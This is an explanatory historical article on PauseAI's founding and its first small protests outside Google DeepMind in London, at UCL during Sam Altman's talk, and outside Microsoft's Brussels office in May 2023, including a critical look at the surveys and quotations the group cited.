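# PauseAI's first protests in Brussels and London in 2023

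## How PauseAI began in spring 2023

PauseAI is a volunteer protest and lobbying group that wants governments to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than the best existing ones. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in spring 2023. Its volunteers held their first street protests that May. Two people stood outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in London, and a few days later five stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group has since grown into a network of national chapters, and PauseAI US is now a separate organisation.

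The protesters took four ideas for granted. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. In a July 2025 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, Meindertsma counts lobbying politicians, writing articles and doing research among those tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Meindertsma expects it soon after AGI, because an AI that can do research can also help to build better AI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers and users intend. It was unsolved in 2023 and still is. PauseAI feared that some company would build a superintelligence before anyone solved alignment.

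### From ChatGPT to Geoffrey Hinton's resignation

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to write and answer questions), in March 2023. About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. FLI asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to one. The pause would not have affected ChatGPT or other products already on the market, because it covered only training, the stage in which a model learns.

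The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on the methods behind current AI. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The count had passed 27,000 by the time of the Brussels protest and 30,000 by September.

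No lab paused its work in response to the letter. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to halt the work, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had by then shifted his hopes to a summit that the British government was preparing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had objected in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time.

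Some critics rejected the letter's premise. Researchers at DAIR, an institute that studies the harms of AI, objected that FLI was worrying about hypothetical risks and overlooking exploited workers, mass data theft and a flood of synthetic media (van Heezik, 2023, *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, in the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for some twenty years, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause. PauseAI's position ended up much closer to Yudkowsky's.

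On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI law urged President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit on controlling advanced AI (Inquirer News, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*, 2023). PauseAI's main demand was therefore already public before the group had drawn attention. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton is another Turing Award winner and did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind GPT-4.

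Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement appeared on 30 May, a week after the Brussels protest. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories.

### Joep Meindertsma

Meindertsma was 31 and ran Ontola, a software firm that tries to give people more control over their data. He had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving citizens in decisions. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he said he had thought about AI safety for around seven years without strong feelings, seeing it as an interesting subject and "somebody else's problem to fix". Around the launch of GPT-4, he began to believe that an AI catastrophe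 could come in his lifetime, and soon. For about two months he cried every few days. He compared the experience to grief, or to being told you have a dangerous disease.

Of the concrete dangers, Meindertsma feared hacking most. A zero-day is a flaw in software that its developers do not yet know about, and he estimated the price of one at about $100,000. If an AI brought that down to cents, attackers could find many at once, while defenders would still need weeks to patch their systems. In *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, a June 2023 article for Euronews, Khatsenkova described the worst case, in which companies and governments connect AI to power grids or weapons and a superintelligent system shuts them down.

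Meindertsma told her there was a real chance that somebody would invent a superintelligent machine within "the next couple of months", which was why he had taken a break from his firm to work only on PauseAI. No such machine appeared that summer, and by November van Heezik was reporting that an AI with the potential to end humanity might arrive within a year.

Accounts differ on what motivated Meindertsma. Van Heezik traces his concern to lectures by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make superintelligence a subject of academic study. Other accounts cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* or the arrival of ChatGPT. Meindertsma himself named GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Greenberg's podcast. These accounts are mostly compatible. Bostrom's lectures or book would explain an interest that, by Meindertsma's own account, went back to about 2016, and the new models would explain his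 decision to act on it in 2023. GPT-4 fits his own description better than ChatGPT does, though he was recalling events from most of a year earlier.

PauseAI's founding date is also uncertain. Press coverage of the Brussels protest in late May said the group had started "a month ago", which would mean late April. Three weeks later, Khatsenkova gave the date as May, as do PauseAI's *About Us* and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Fortune adds that the FLI letter inspired the group's name, which puts the founding after the letter. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* says the British government announced its summit "just 5 weeks" after the first PauseAI protest. The announcement came on 7 June, which would put that protest around 3 May, more than two weeks before the London protests began. The five weeks may instead run from the founding. PauseAI would then have started in the first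 days of May, and a reporter at the end of the month could fairly have rounded the interval up to a month. This is a guess, so "spring 2023" is the safer date.

### A Discord server and a website

In its first weeks PauseAI consisted of a website and a server on the chat platform Discord, and it had no paid staff. Anyone who wanted to join a protest signed up on Discord, discussed the plan there and read a code of conduct for protesters. PauseAI introduces itself as a "community of volunteers" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post.

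Khatsenkova reports that PauseAI had nearly 300 members in June 2023. In the Clearer Thinking interview, which came out in April 2024, Meindertsma said the Discord server had about 800 people. He probably recorded it around the turn of the year, since he dates the FLI letter to "about nine months ago". Neither number is a good guide to turnout, since the largest protest he could recall at that point had drawn maybe 20 people.

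Many of those who turned out were software engineers or had other technical backgrounds, and Meindertsma wanted a wider mix. Volunteers did what they could, such as designing posters or writing to members of parliament. Local volunteers organised their own protests, including the two-person one in London. They discussed where to hold them and looked for places with people around and an obvious connection to the subject. After six months, the group was still largely a Discord server on which Meindertsma did much of the work and others helped occasionally. It now has a chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board.

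He wanted to protest partly because journalists cover protests and people share the pictures, which makes the subject better known. He was also thinking of the volunteers themselves. When he told people that AI might kill everyone, many flatly denied it, and others said they would rather not think about it. He hoped they would find the news easier to believe if it came with something they could do.

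He was also willing to adjust his message to win support. In June 2023 he helped start a Dutch petition calling on politicians to take control of AI. He told van Heezik that his first draft had emphasized existential risk more, but fewer people would have signed it, so the final text focused on bias, disinformation and privacy.

### Why governments, and why a summit first

FLI had written to the labs in the first instance. PauseAI went straight to governments, for reasons that PauseAI (2023) set out in the press release for its Brussels protest and has repeated with small changes ever since. The argument assumes that more powerful AI could be catastrophic, and then runs as follows:

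1. AI companies are competing to build the most powerful systems, and any company that stopped would lose ground to the rest.
2. So no company will stop of its own accord, and governments have to impose the pause.
3. A country that imposed a pause only on itself would lose ground to other countries, so each has a reason not to go first.
4. So many countries have to pause together, under a treaty.
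5. Governments have to meet to negotiate a treaty, so somebody must first call a summit.

This is why PauseAI, which wanted to stop the training of giant AI models, spent its first months asking for a conference. Its stated "primary goal" was to persuade one government to organise the conference.

The labs' response to the FLI letter is consistent with the first two steps of the argument but does not prove them, since a lab that thought the danger was small would also have carried on. The statement of 30 May is better evidence, because Altman and Hassabis signed it, acknowledging a risk of extinction, and kept building. Competition would explain this, and so would the motive Meindertsma guesses at, that each man trusts himself with the technology more than he trusts anyone else. Which explanation is right hardly matters for the argument, because someone who believes he has to build the technology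 first will not stop alone either.

PauseAI has wavered a little on the third step. "Nations compete just like companies compete," Meindertsma told Khatsenkova in June 2023. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls on individual countries to pause immediately, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading labs are. It also concedes that no country can be expected to maintain a pause for long if the others do not follow. In July 2025 Meindertsma again said, this time to Corporate Crime Reporter, that no nation would pause alone.

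PauseAI's examples of treaties that worked are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lived pollutants. Neither required countries to give up a race they hoped to win. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, which PauseAI also uses. Its 2024 proposal includes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, whose approval every large training run would need.

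Enforcement would depend on hardware. The largest models need specialised chips, and nearly all of these pass through a few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A regulator that tracked chip sales would know who could train a dangerous model. Meindertsma is optimistic because he thinks that a superintelligence is probably harder to build than a nuclear bomb, and that the world can keep countries from building bombs. That effort has only partly succeeded, as nine states have nuclear weapons.

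The argument leaves open when the pause would end. FLI had asked for at least six months. PauseAI wants the halt to last until developers can build such systems "provably safe", by which Meindertsma means a mathematical guarantee that a system will not, for instance, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Greenberg pressed him on this. An AI that can find the flaws in its owner's code can find them in anybody's, so it is hard to see what a proof of its safety would look like. Meindertsma conceded most of the point. He does not know how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one, and he is not convinced that anyone can. But he argued that governments can lift a pause whenever they choose, whereas nobody can take back a superintelligence. That is a fair reason to stop, but companies would still not know what they had to show in order to start again.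 Governments would have to settle that before they could write the treaty.

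## The protests outside Google DeepMind in London, 19 to 22 May 2023

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London (UCL), organised PauseAI's first protest in London. He is the only contact listed in the plan on PauseAI's website, and he hoped to bring up to 30 people. The plan was to stand outside DeepMind's offices in Handyside Street, King's Cross, from noon to 2 pm on Friday 19 May. On Saturday and Sunday they would protest at the same times outside EAG London, a conference of the effective altruism movement. They would return to DeepMind on Monday 22 May from 5 to 8 pm.

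### What Stewart wanted from each session

The DeepMind sessions were meant to put social pressure on the company and other AI labs, and to tell the public about the threat from AGI. Friday's session covered the lunch break and Monday's covered the end of the working day, so the protesters could expect to meet both employees and passers-by.

Stewart was looking for recruits outside EAG London. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many people who work on AI risk come from the movement. Most people at the conference probably already knew that AI might be dangerous, but it was harder to persuade them that protesting was a good idea. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently written before the London protest, Stewart asked why nobody was using direct action to pause AI. In the comments, he was surprised at how unpopular the idea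 of picketing OpenAI was on LessWrong, a related forum.

One commenter objected that one more climate protest could do little harm because climate protest already had a long history, whereas an early protest about AI could set the tone for everything after it. Stewart responded by asking whether climate protest had done more harm than good, which does not really answer the objection. He had a better reply to the worry that a pause in one country would leave AI development to worse governments elsewhere. He proposed a global movement to press many governments at once for a joint moratorium, which is close to PauseAI's own argument for a treaty.

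Stewart borrowed his account of how protest works from the climate movement. In this account, activists cause disruption, which brings publicity and moral outrage, and people start to think about something they had been ignoring. Politicians may then act. His examples of direct action ranged from pickets and strikes to roadblocks, office occupations and sabotage of computing infrastructure.

Volunteers in London planned to stay on the public pavement, talk respectfully and perhaps dress up, without causing disruption. The tone would be "informative, inclusive and even humorous", and PauseAI described the protest as "non-arrestable". This made the protest easier for newcomers to join and less likely to antagonise DeepMind's staff, but it omitted the first step of Stewart's own theory. He needed another way to get publicity, so he planned to send newspapers a press release and post on the forums.

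He was also unsure what to say. The plan lists nearly thirty possible slogans, from "Solve alignment first" to a question about whether AI would do to humans what humans did to the Neanderthals. One slogan gives a 30% chance of a bad outcome from superintelligence and attributes the figure to AI safety researchers. It is probably based on a 2021 survey of 44 such researchers, which Stewart cited in a reply on the forum and which found a median estimate of 32.5%. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career studying the danger, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

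Stewart did not know which messages worked best, so he decided against printing flyers or a large batch of placards. He planned to hand out copies of the FLI open letter instead, and possibly an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky had written for TIME. Yudkowsky had rejected the six-month pause that FLI had called for as too short. In the plan, PauseAI demanded a moratorium on AGI development but did not specify its length.

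Stewart also hoped the protest would become regular, perhaps weekly, but it did not. The next London protest that PauseAI lists as its own took place in Parliament Square on 8 June.

### Two men, a banner and brownies

The fullest account is a local newspaper story, *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023), published in the Camden New Journal on 26 May. The two campaigners Foot found outside DeepMind were Stewart and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer. They had a banner, which Stewart had planned for two people to hold, and a small stall with academic papers and chocolate brownies. They stressed that DeepMind was not their only target.

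Stewart's main argument was that a few years earlier people had thought AI as intelligent as humans was decades away, while some now said it was years or even months away. He called AI "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change", and added that the economy was not ready for the disruption AI was already causing.

He also used an argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had described the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as humanity's first contact with AI. Stewart said humanity had lost that encounter, and pointed to polarisation, addiction and a loss of trust in information. The argument was that if weak systems had done so much damage, much stronger ones could do more. This does not show that AI could cause extinction, but passers-by in King's Cross might already have believed that social media had done harm.

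Miller said that AI grows more useful and more fun as it grows more dangerous, until at some point "it goes the other way". People who judge the technology by how well it serves them would therefore get no warning. He expected the change to come with a "take-off", in which an AI improves itself, the improved version makes a still better one, and progress stops depending on the pace of human researchers. This requires AI to be able to do AI research, and each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Miller gave no argument for the second condition in the remarks that Foot printed.

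Miller compared the debate to the early days of climate change, when experts had raised the alarm but the public had not yet caught up. Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind and instead quoted its website, where the company promised to act as "responsible pioneers".

According to Foot's headline, the protest was the "first ever" demonstration against AI. The quotation marks suggest the phrase came from the campaigners. The claim is doubtful because Stewart had noted in his own forum post that picketing of AI offices "already seems to be happening".

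### Which session Foot saw

Foot does not date the protest directly, but he places it on the day when job cuts at BT, the telecoms company, dominated the British news. BT announced on Thursday 18 May that it would cut as many as 55,000 jobs by 2030 and give some of the work to AI, according to Associated Press' *UK telecom company BT plans to shed up to 55,000 jobs* (2023). Wise (2023) reported the cuts for The Independent by mid-morning, in *BT to shed up to 55,000 jobs amid shift to AI*.

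Foot almost certainly described the Friday session. Stewart had nothing planned for that Thursday. The Friday session began at noon the next day, when the cuts would still have been prominent in the papers, and by Monday evening they were four days old. Foot is also a little imprecise about other dates. He puts the FLI letter in April, though it appeared in March, and says the London protest coincided with ones in San Francisco and Brussels, which PauseAI lists for 20 and 23 May.

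There is one hint that the Monday session also took place. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance…*, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on Wednesday 24 May that protesters from "a group calling itself Pause AI" had begun picketing DeepMind "earlier this week". The Monday session is the only one planned at DeepMind that fits this timing. But Kahn does not claim to have seen the picket, and a reporter who heard about it second-hand could easily have put Friday's protest in the wrong week.

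No known account describes the two days outside EAG London. PauseAI's list has a single entry for "19th - 22nd of May, Google DeepMind", which repeats the planned dates and does not show that anyone turned up on each day. Stewart and Miller may have spent the weekend outside the conference, possibly with others. It is not known how many recruits they found, if any.

### The Islington Tribune's claim

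In February 2025, Jones described the protest in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI* as the first PauseAI protest in the UK, and mentioned a table, banner, papers and brownies. Jones had spoken to Miller, but Foot's article already included every detail, so Jones's account adds little independent evidence about who was there.

In June 2025 Foot wrote in the Islington Tribune article *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that "the Tribune was the only media to report on the group's protest in 2023." He presumably meant his own article of May 2023, which seems to have run in both papers because it has a joke picture of a robot editing the Tribune.

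Taken literally, the claim is false. Kahn mentioned the DeepMind picket on 24 May, two days before Foot's article came out, and again on 26 May. In the Fortune newsletter *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, Kahn (2023) wrote that protesters had picketed DeepMind's London headquarters "in the past week". Politico's report on the Brussels protest also mentioned London in a clause.

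A narrower version of the claim is accurate, in that Foot seems to have been the only journalist who gave the protest its own article and asked the protesters why they had come. Kahn's two mentions of it are one sentence each, and he named none of the protesters. A week after Foot's claim, Loubser wrote more carefully in the Tribune article *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that the paper had "first reported on" the movement when Stewart and Miller staged their two-man protest. That is true if it refers to the Tribune's own first report, but not if it means that no other outlet had reported on the movement earlier.

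### Sam Altman at UCL, 24 May

Two days after the last planned session at DeepMind, Sam Altman spoke at UCL on a tour during which he had already met several heads of government. The queue for the 985-seat auditorium ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down the block. Kahn counted "a half-dozen young men" along the queue with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI.

Other counts are similar. In TIME's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, Perrigo (2023) reports "a handful" of protesters, as does The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*. A first-person article on Infotechzy (2026) mentions only "two or three people", but it was written from memory almost three years later, so Kahn's count from the day itself is more reliable.

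Stewart also helped to organise this protest. He told Kahn that his group shared many goals with PauseAI but was not affiliated with it. This is odd, because he had just run PauseAI's protest at DeepMind, which Kahn seems not to have known. PauseAI lists the UCL protest as "not officially PauseAI", so Stewart was probably speaking only for the people protesting with him that afternoon. PauseAI was a volunteer network only a few weeks old, and the same person could act for it and for another group within days.

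The tone was sharper than at DeepMind. One protester used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex, and a sign read "Stop the suicide AGI race". The protesters also handed out leaflets against Altman's "dangerous vision for the future". They still talked with curious members of the audience.

Stewart's demand was more specific than anything in the DeepMind plan. He wanted no systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment. To support this, he cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Kahn discussed a 2022 survey with a similar result in his newsletter and added that a quarter of the researchers surveyed put the chance at zero.

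Gideon Futerman, a 20-year-old Oxford student, tried to answer people who thought Altman was exaggerating. He told The Verge that if Altman was "selling a grift", OpenAI was hyping systems with enough known harms to justify stopping them, and that if Altman was right, the dangers were far larger. The first half of this argument is weak because a halt to training new models would leave existing products on the market. Harms from those products, such as biased or false output, call for rules on the products themselves.

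After the talk, Altman came out to speak to the protesters. Both Stewart and Futerman described the conversation to reporters, so the passing remark in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Leave the EU* that he "dodged a few protestors" is misleading. According to Futerman, Altman said he understood their concerns but that safety and capabilities could not be separated. He also denied that OpenAI was in a race and doubted that anyone could stop the development of AI.

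Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), which relays a report in The Guardian, gives a fuller version of what is probably the same conversation. A student asks why anyone should take the risk if AGI may be so dangerous. Altman agrees that a race would be bad, but argues that safety can come only with "capability progress", because researchers have to build stronger systems to learn how they work. Business Insider says the talk was to an Oxford business society, but the sign it quotes is nearly the same as the one at UCL, and the student sounds like Futerman.

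Altman's point is the most serious objection to a pause that the protesters heard that week. If researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by studying them, a pause also delays the research that is supposed to end it. But this holds only if new systems are safe enough to study. Stewart wanted to know why Altman believed they would be, but did not find out in the minute or so they had. "I left that conversation slightly more worried than I was before," he told The Verge.

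### Why UCL made the news

The UCL protest was covered in Fortune, TIME and The Verge, with quotations and photographs, while the DeepMind protest got one article in the local press. The two protests were alike in most ways that might matter to an editor. Stewart was at both, they took place in the same city within a week, and the protesters wanted roughly the same thing. Both were also small, with six people at one and two at the other.

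Altman's presence is the obvious explanation for the difference in coverage, and the reporters' stories support it. They had come to UCL to hear him. Perrigo's story was about his threat to pull OpenAI out of the EU, and Kahn's headline was about Elon Musk. Both reporters could get a dissenting view from the protesters just outside, whereas covering the DeepMind picket would have required a separate trip to King's Cross to see two men with a plate of brownies. Kahn mentioned that picket twice in Fortune, both times in a passage about the protest against Altman.

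Foot did not need Altman for a story. The Camden New Journal covers King's Cross, and a local paper can write a story about two people there with something unusual to say. BT's announcement also helped, because Foot could connect their worries to jobs his readers had just heard about.

Some of the difference may come from the protest itself. A megaphone and an accusation against a famous man are more newsworthy than a stall of academic papers, and the conversation afterwards gave reporters material they could not have got at DeepMind. But most of this depended on Altman being there, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of the protest from the effect of his presence.

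The business magazine's coverage helped the protesters' demand more than it helped PauseAI, which was then two months old. Kahn ended his discussion of AI safety by writing that the most sensible course might be for the companies to follow the protesters' advice. However, he was referring to students at UCL, whose organiser had just told him they had nothing to do with PauseAI.

A protest did not need a famous target to get wider coverage either. On the day before Altman's talk, five people protested outside an office in Brussels with nobody famous present, and both Politico and Euronews reported it.

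## The protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office, 23 May 2023

PauseAI planned its Brussels protest for Tuesday 23 May, from 11:45 to 13:00, outside the Microsoft Innovation Center at 51 Rue Montoyer. The building is in the European Quarter, close to the main EU institutions, and Microsoft used it as its lobbying office. Microsoft was holding an event about AI that day, so the protesters could hope to meet people from the technology industry and EU politics entering or leaving.

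### Why Microsoft, and why that week

PauseAI said it chose Microsoft mainly because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had no office outside the United States yet, and Microsoft, its largest backer, was the nearest substitute in Brussels. The $13 billion figure was a press estimate. OpenAI (2023) had announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" in January, after earlier investments in 2019 and 2021, but Microsoft did not disclose the amount, according to DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023).

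PauseAI also thought Microsoft was in a good position to "take responsibility" and support a pause. This is compatible with the group's argument that competition prevents any company from stopping, because a company can keep building while its rivals do and still favour a rule that would stop all of them at once. Microsoft also had a selfish reason to want such a rule, since a pause in May 2023 would have left OpenAI in the lead.

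The protest took place while the EU was still working on the AI Act, its main law on AI, which the European Commission had drafted in 2021. The European Parliament expected to vote on its position in June, according to Telecoms Chamber's *European Commission Google chiefs plot AI pact*. VOA Africa reported that the Parliament and the member countries had not yet started negotiating with each other.

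Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Brussels that week to meet several commissioners. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, reported that the Act could take up to three years to apply in full, and that the Commission and Google wanted a voluntary "AI pact" in the meantime. Sam Altman was also touring Europe. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the pact, announced his agreement with Pichai, and hours later Reuters quoted Altman as saying that the first draft of the Act would amount to "over-regulating". PauseAI's announcement of the protest mentioned neither Pichai's visit nor Altman's tour, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

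The Act and the pact dealt mainly with how companies would sell and use AI models, on the assumption that they would keep training stronger ones. PauseAI wanted that training to stop, so its demand did not fit into the negotiations as an amendment to the Act. This was another reason it asked for a summit.

### Five people on the Rue Montoyer

Gian Volpicelli covered the protest for Politico in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (2023). He counted five protesters, from a group with about 140 members on its Discord server. One placard warned of a "10 percent extinction risk". Another read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all", according to a newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum by Nik Samoylov of the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group.

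Five people out of 140 is a turnout of under 4%, but most of the others could not easily have come. Discord members can live anywhere, and PauseAI's volunteers in London and San Francisco had held their own protests in the previous four days. The Brussels protest was about as large as the one at UCL the next afternoon. Turnout in Brussels was much higher in February 2026, when around 100 people demonstrated outside the European Parliament, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

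Microsoft gave Politico a statement, whereas DeepMind had given the Camden New Journal none. Microsoft explained its position more fully five weeks later, when its president, Brad Smith, spoke in Brussels. Smith (2023) wrote in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that focusing only on AI's opportunities was not enough, and that the risks deserved equal determination. The protesters could have agreed with that, but the event was called "Embracing the AI Opportunity", and Microsoft clearly did not intend to stop developing AI.

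### The press release

PauseAI wrote its press release in Dutch and English but not French, the main language of Brussels, perhaps because the group came from Utrecht and was writing for Dutch newspapers and the international press. In the release, it called on governments to discuss the dangers of AI at a summit. It said a pause should be used to write AI laws, work on alignment and let society adjust. On the page announcing the protest, PauseAI said the pause should last until "we are sufficiently prepared", which is even vaguer than the condition it set later, "provably safe".

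The placard was based on a claim near the top of the release, where PauseAI wrote that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI would mean the end of humanity. PauseAI then asked whether readers would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which is very probably also the survey Stewart cited at UCL the next day. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

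The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers for "extremely bad" were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
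| Mean | 14% |
| Respondents who gave at least 10% | 48% |
| Respondents who gave 0% | 25% |

PauseAI rounded 48% up to half, which is harmless. It also attributed the respondents' views to AI researchers in general, although more than 3,500 of those contacted had not replied. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, but the response rate alone doesn't show whether they are. Finally, PauseAI took "extremely bad" to mean the end of humanity, but extinction was only the example in the question, and a respondent might have had a permanent dictatorship in mind.

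AI Impacts had noticed this last problem and asked some of the respondents a more exact question. They gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another subset gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. It is odd that the second figure is higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways this could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that people find a more specific story more plausible.

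The question about control would have supported PauseAI better than the one it used. Its median answer was 10%, so at least half of respondents gave 10% or more, and it was explicitly about extinction. But only about 160 people answered it, and PauseAI would have had to ignore the lower answer to the broader question. When AI Impacts ran a larger version of the survey in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. "About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey" would have described the evidence fairly. The placard was less fair because it presented 10% as the risk itself, although the median answer to the main question was 5%.

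### The aeroplane

Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors had already opened a New York Times article with the aeroplane comparison in March 2023. The same article contains the argument about social media that Stewart used in King's Cross.

The comparison's main weakness is that aircraft engineers have the aeroplane's drawings and test results, and records of how often similar ones have crashed. The researchers in the survey were judging a machine that nobody had designed, so their 10% is much closer to a guess than an engineer's estimate would be. They also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the risk at zero.

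The comparison also leaves out the reasons for boarding the plane. To reach a hospital, a seriously ill person might take a flight with a 10% chance of crashing. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, compared with 31% for the two bad outcomes combined.

Neither point makes the flight acceptable, though. If half of the engineers put the chance of a crash at 10% and a quarter were sure that nothing could go wrong, most people would still refuse to board until the engineers had resolved their disagreement. PauseAI was asking for roughly that kind of delay. And unlike a passenger, who chooses only for himself, a company that builds a superintelligence chooses for everyone. The better objection to PauseAI is that superintelligence can't be postponed, because somebody else will build it anyway. The proposed treaty was meant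 to address that.

### Quotations, signatures and an IQ score

To show that the AI industry was afraid, PauseAI quoted four men who had invested or worked in it. Altman did write that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but that was on his blog in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. PauseAI gave no date and introduced him as the company's chief executive. Including the date might have embarrassed him more, since he had gone on to build what he had warned about.

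The quotation from Bill Gates is worse. PauseAI had him saying that "AI could decide that humans are a threat". In a March 2023 essay, Gates had asked whether a machine could decide this, answered "possibly", and added that the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. PauseAI turned his question into a statement and left out the remark about urgency that contradicted the release's main point. The English version also describes Gates as "co-founder of Microsoft, owning 50% of OpenAI", which reads as if he personally owned half of OpenAI. The Dutch version clearly attributes the 50% to Microsoft, but this is also misleading because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, as OpenAI had repeated when it announced the investment in January.

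Elon Musk's remark about "civilizational destruction" needs no correction. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had said he had not met anyone in an AI lab who put the risk of a next-generation model "blowing up the planet" below 1%. This would be striking if it were true of the labs in general, but Tallinn was describing only the people he had met. PauseAI presented him as an investor and did not mention that he also co-founded FLI.

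PauseAI wrote that the FLI letter had over 27,000 signatures, "mostly by AI researchers and tech luminaries". The number is right, but the description is probably wrong. Anyone could sign the letter online, and a majority would have been more than 13,500 people. AI Impacts had divided all the authors from the two 2021 conferences between its own survey and another, and found addresses for about 4,271 in its share. If the shares were similar, the two conferences had something like 10,000 authors between them. For PauseAI's description to be true, nearly all of them would have had to sign, along with several thousand other researchers or luminaries. This is only a rough check, because some AI researchers do not publish at these conferences, but the well-known names at the top of the list were almost certainly a small minority of the signatories.

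The claim that GPT-4 had "a verbal IQ of 155" probably comes from Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, by the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen. Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal part of the Wechsler test, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and estimated a score of 155, higher than 99.9% of the Americans used to set the test's scale. The article does not name the model tested. ChatGPT used an older model unless the user paid for GPT-4, so PauseAI may have attributed the score to the wrong one.

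Roivainen used five of the six verbal subtests, leaving out the one for short-term memory. Much of what remained tested vocabulary and general knowledge, where a system trained on a large part of the internet has an obvious advantage. The chatbot could not work out the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. Roivainen concluded that IQ tests do not measure some aspects of intelligence, so the article is weak support for the idea that AI was close to outthinking people.

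PauseAI was more careful about GPT-4's limits, conceding that the model could not hack effectively or write computer viruses. It added that these skills might be only a few innovations away, and that the pace of investment was quickly bringing them closer. But Meindertsma did not exaggerate what the model could already do, even though hacking was the danger he feared most.

### What Politico and Euronews made of it

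Volpicelli found the protest funny. He called the group "rag-tag" and the protest "puny". The article's web address contains what looks like an earlier headline, about anti-AI protesters ("well, five of them") descending on Brussels. "Anti-AI" was inaccurate, since PauseAI did not object to the AI systems already in use.

But the reporter explained what the group wanted and noted that influential people wanted much the same. That was probably the most useful thing a reporter could do for PauseAI in May 2023, because five strangers with placards are harder to dismiss once readers know that Musk and thousands of others had signed a letter with a similar demand. The joke may even be why the article was written, since five people taking on Microsoft makes a better story than fifty.

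Samoylov wrote that PauseAI had "made headlines in Politico Pro", Politico's subscription service for people who work in policy. If so, news of the protest reached some of the officials and lobbyists it was meant for, most of whom had not seen it in person.

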